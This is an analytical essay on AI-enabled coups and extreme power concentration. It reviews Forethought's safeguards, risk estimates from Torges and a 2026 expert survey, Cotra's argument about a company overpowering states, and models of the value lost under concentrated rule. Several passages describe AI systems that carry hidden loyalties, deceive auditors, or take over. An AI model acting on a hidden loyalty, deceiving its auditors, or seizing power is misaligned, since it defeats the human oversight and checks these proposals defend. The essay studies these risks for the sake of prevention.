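Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Auditors should have access to a model's internal workings, its training data and the code used to train it, since a model built to deceive would also pass ordinary tests. Security measures should protect against a company's own executives as well as outside thieves.

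Other proposals would keep several institutions strong enough to check one another. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. If the president's AI had a hidden loyalty, a legislature that had to use it to investigate the president would be in a poor position.

The rule about following the law can be hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court may each claim to be acting legally. The designers would have to decide in advance whose interpretation the system should follow. Commanders may also dislike a weapon that can refuse an order they consider legal. But if the weapon obeys whenever a commander insists, the rule does little to stop the people best placed to stage a coup.

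Forethought also relies on contracts, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But in the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon could still punish Anthropic and turn to other suppliers. A restriction in a contract is much stronger if all the leading developers insist on it.

A leader who wants to take power could try to remove any of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power would not fight to create one, and that removing a safeguard may alert others who would lose out. As long as nobody knows who will end up with the most powerful AI, even leaders have reason to accept limits that would also bind their rivals. They will have less reason to do so once one of them is clearly ahead, which is a reason to adopt the limits early.

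### Estimates of the risk

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Forethought published the estimate in its newsletter on November 16. Torges assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it.

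| Route | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | 2–10%, with a midpoint of 6% |
| AI company leaders take control without a head of government | About 8% in total |
| Other routes, including a democratic leader allied with an AI company and a deal between leaders of the most powerful states | About 9%, the remainder |

The two largest risks are an alliance between a democratic leader and an AI company, and an autocracy that overtakes its rivals, so heads of government are involved in most of the total risk. Torges leaves out the slow losses of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which nobody deliberately seizes power.

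These numbers are mostly judgement. Torges combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, then added the middle of each range. Using the low or high end of the range for the autocratic route alone would change the total to 19% or 27%. The estimate for nearly every route also includes a 70% chance that one country gains enough advantage to dominate the rest. If that chance were 35%, the total would fall by almost half.

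That 70% assumes a very large change from the present. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. The 23% is also conditional on getting aligned superintelligence this century. If the chance of that were 50%, the risk from such worlds would be about 11.5%.

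Few people work on the subject. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* names Forethought as the main group, and Forethought published both the coup scenarios and Torges's estimate. The two may therefore rest on similar assumptions, so their agreement isn't strong independent evidence.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) put a different question to a larger panel, surveying 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds of the Delphi method, the experts gave anonymous ratings and reasons, saw one another's answers, and could change their own. Those with relevant expertise, on average, gave an 18% chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030, with a confidence interval of 12% to 25%. Their average estimate fell to 11% assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures.

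Catastrophic harm in the survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as a global collapse of democracy. The power centralisation category also covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A large economic loss could therefore count even if nobody seized power, so the 18% can't confirm or refute Torges's 23%. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only the category of weapons and cyberattacks was chosen more often.

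The experts also expected countermeasures to help less with power centralisation than with competition between developers, where their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7%. For most of the 24 risks, they gave AI developers and governments the main responsibility for prevention. But the leaders of these organisations are also the people who might seize power, so someone else needs to be able to check them.

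### Whether a company could overpower a state

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how a small lead could become decisive. The top AI companies are now within a few months of one another. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a much larger gap in ability than it does today.

If a model's capability doubles every six months, a company with a three-month lead has a model about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time fell to two weeks, the same lead would make it about 90 times as capable. As Cotra puts it, we might then have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude", because police and soldiers might have no adequate defence except the company's own product.

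Torges gives company leaders only about 8% because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and can stop it. The export order of June 2026 supports this, since Anthropic switched off its two best models for every customer. But a company that kept its best system secret might give the government much less warning than Anthropic did by selling Fable 5. When Forethought published its report in 2025, no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do, and the White House accord that Görgen criticises did not create a public authority to receive reports.

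A government with the power to stop a company could also use that power to take it over. One reader told Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was more likely, with the executive branch deciding what frontier models are trained to do. This fits Torges's estimate that heads of government pose more of the danger than companies acting alone.

The rapid spread of AI capabilities protects better against a seizure of power while progress is fairly steady. Open models are only months behind the frontier, so a group with exclusive access wouldn't keep it for long. Cotra's argument is about the case where a lead of months matters much more. A copied model also needs chips, so a group that can run a thousand copies is still at a disadvantage against one that can run a million.

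Keeping several companies at a similar level would help prevent any one from dominating, but Cotra points out that a close race also leaves each with less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check that companies followed both rules.

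The first rule would have made Anthropic sell Mythos Preview to the public, including criminals, as soon as its own staff used it. A narrower rule could require access for approved auditors, rival developers and several branches of government. The narrower rule would still end the company's exclusive access, but the approved users would need to be independent of whoever approved them.

### How much value would be lost

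The expected loss from a seizure of power depends on how likely it is and what kind of ruler it would produce. If the probability is 23% and a seizure would reduce the future's value by 90%, the expected loss is about 21%. If a seizure would reduce that value by only 30%, the expected loss is about 7%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare a coup with AI takeover in *AI-enabled coups*, a post about their report. In both cases, superhuman AI seizes power, for itself or for the few people who control it. The post adds that rule by one person might be even worse than rule by AI. In an earlier essay, Davidson argued that developers train AI systems to be honest and considerate, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people. Someone who seizes control of the world is also likely to be worse than average, since a scrupulous person would be less willing to try.

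The best reply is that an AI system that takes over is also unusual. Its takeover would show that its training had failed, so its earlier good behavior would be weak evidence of its goals. It might not care about people, while most human rulers would want at least some people to live well. Davidson's claim is therefore plausible for a sadistic ruler but weak for an ordinary one. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about 80,000 Hours' article, reports another objection, that the difference between AI and human takeover isn't very important because people would lose most of the future's value either way.

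A ruler with unlimited power might still improve. Fear of rivals drives much of the cruelty of dictators, and this ruler would have no rivals to fear. He would also be so rich that even slight goodwill could be enough to make billions of people comfortable. But people often change their minds because someone contradicts them or a plan fails, and a ruler surrounded by dependants and obedient AI systems could avoid both. He might also use those systems to find better arguments for what he already believed.

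A long reign helps only if the ruler leaves his mistakes open to correction. He might need to ask for honest criticism only once, and if there is a 1% chance each year that he asks, he will probably do so within a century. But he might also make his present values permanent, for instance by ordering his AI systems never to let anyone change them. If there is a 3% chance of that each year, it will happen first about three times in four. Both rates are invented for illustration.

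When more people share power, the outcome depends less on any one person's character. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this with three groups. A few people have the right values and would devote most of their resources to doing good, an equally small group wants the same resources for other ends, and everyone else cares little about resources in distant space. The value achieved is the first group's share of the resources the two small groups control. If each small group makes up one in 10,000 people and chance decides who holds power, the model gives these averages.

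| People in power | Average share of possible value achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

The share levels off at half because rivals are as common as do-gooders. The group behind a real coup would probably do worse than the table shows, because 25 close allies are less varied than 25 strangers.

Having more people in power also makes it more likely that one of them would destroy everything. If one person in a million would do so, a group of 10,000 powerholders has a 1% chance of including such a person, and a group of a million has a 63% chance. In the post's models, which weigh benefits and dangers like these, the best number of powerholders is somewhere between 10,000 and a million, though the post's author suspects it is higher.

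The model's result depends on good values being rare and vastly better than ordinary decency. Someone who thinks that peace, health and freedom would achieve most of the possible value will expect much less to be lost under a kind dictator. The model also leaves out the objection that it is wrong for some people to dominate others. Even if a million people held power, each would rule about 8,000 others, who would have no way to remove their rulers.

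### When fear of a coup encourages another

The fictional director of the US project seizes power partly because he fears what the Pentagon would do with his technology. In another of Forethought's scenarios, officers stage a coup because they think the civilian government is endangering national security. Real people could likewise cite warnings about AI-enabled coups to claim that they must take control before someone worse does.

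Suppose an AI company's leaders believe there is a 20% chance that the president will seize power. If they seize it first, they replace a 20% chance of unaccountable rule with near certainty, and the public has only their word that they would rule better. They could instead support limits on both themselves and the president. A company that wants outside audits of military AI but refuses them for its own models is asking for an advantage over the president.

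Another possible response is to spread AI more widely through open-weight models, but CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* points out that these require strong defences against misuse. Forethought would restrict capabilities according to their danger. It would share tools for strategy and general intellectual work widely, ideally with the public, and keep weapons research under the supervision of several parts of government.

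The supervisors would need their own computing power as well as access to the models. If Congress had to run its copy in the president's data centres, he could switch it off when Congress needed it.
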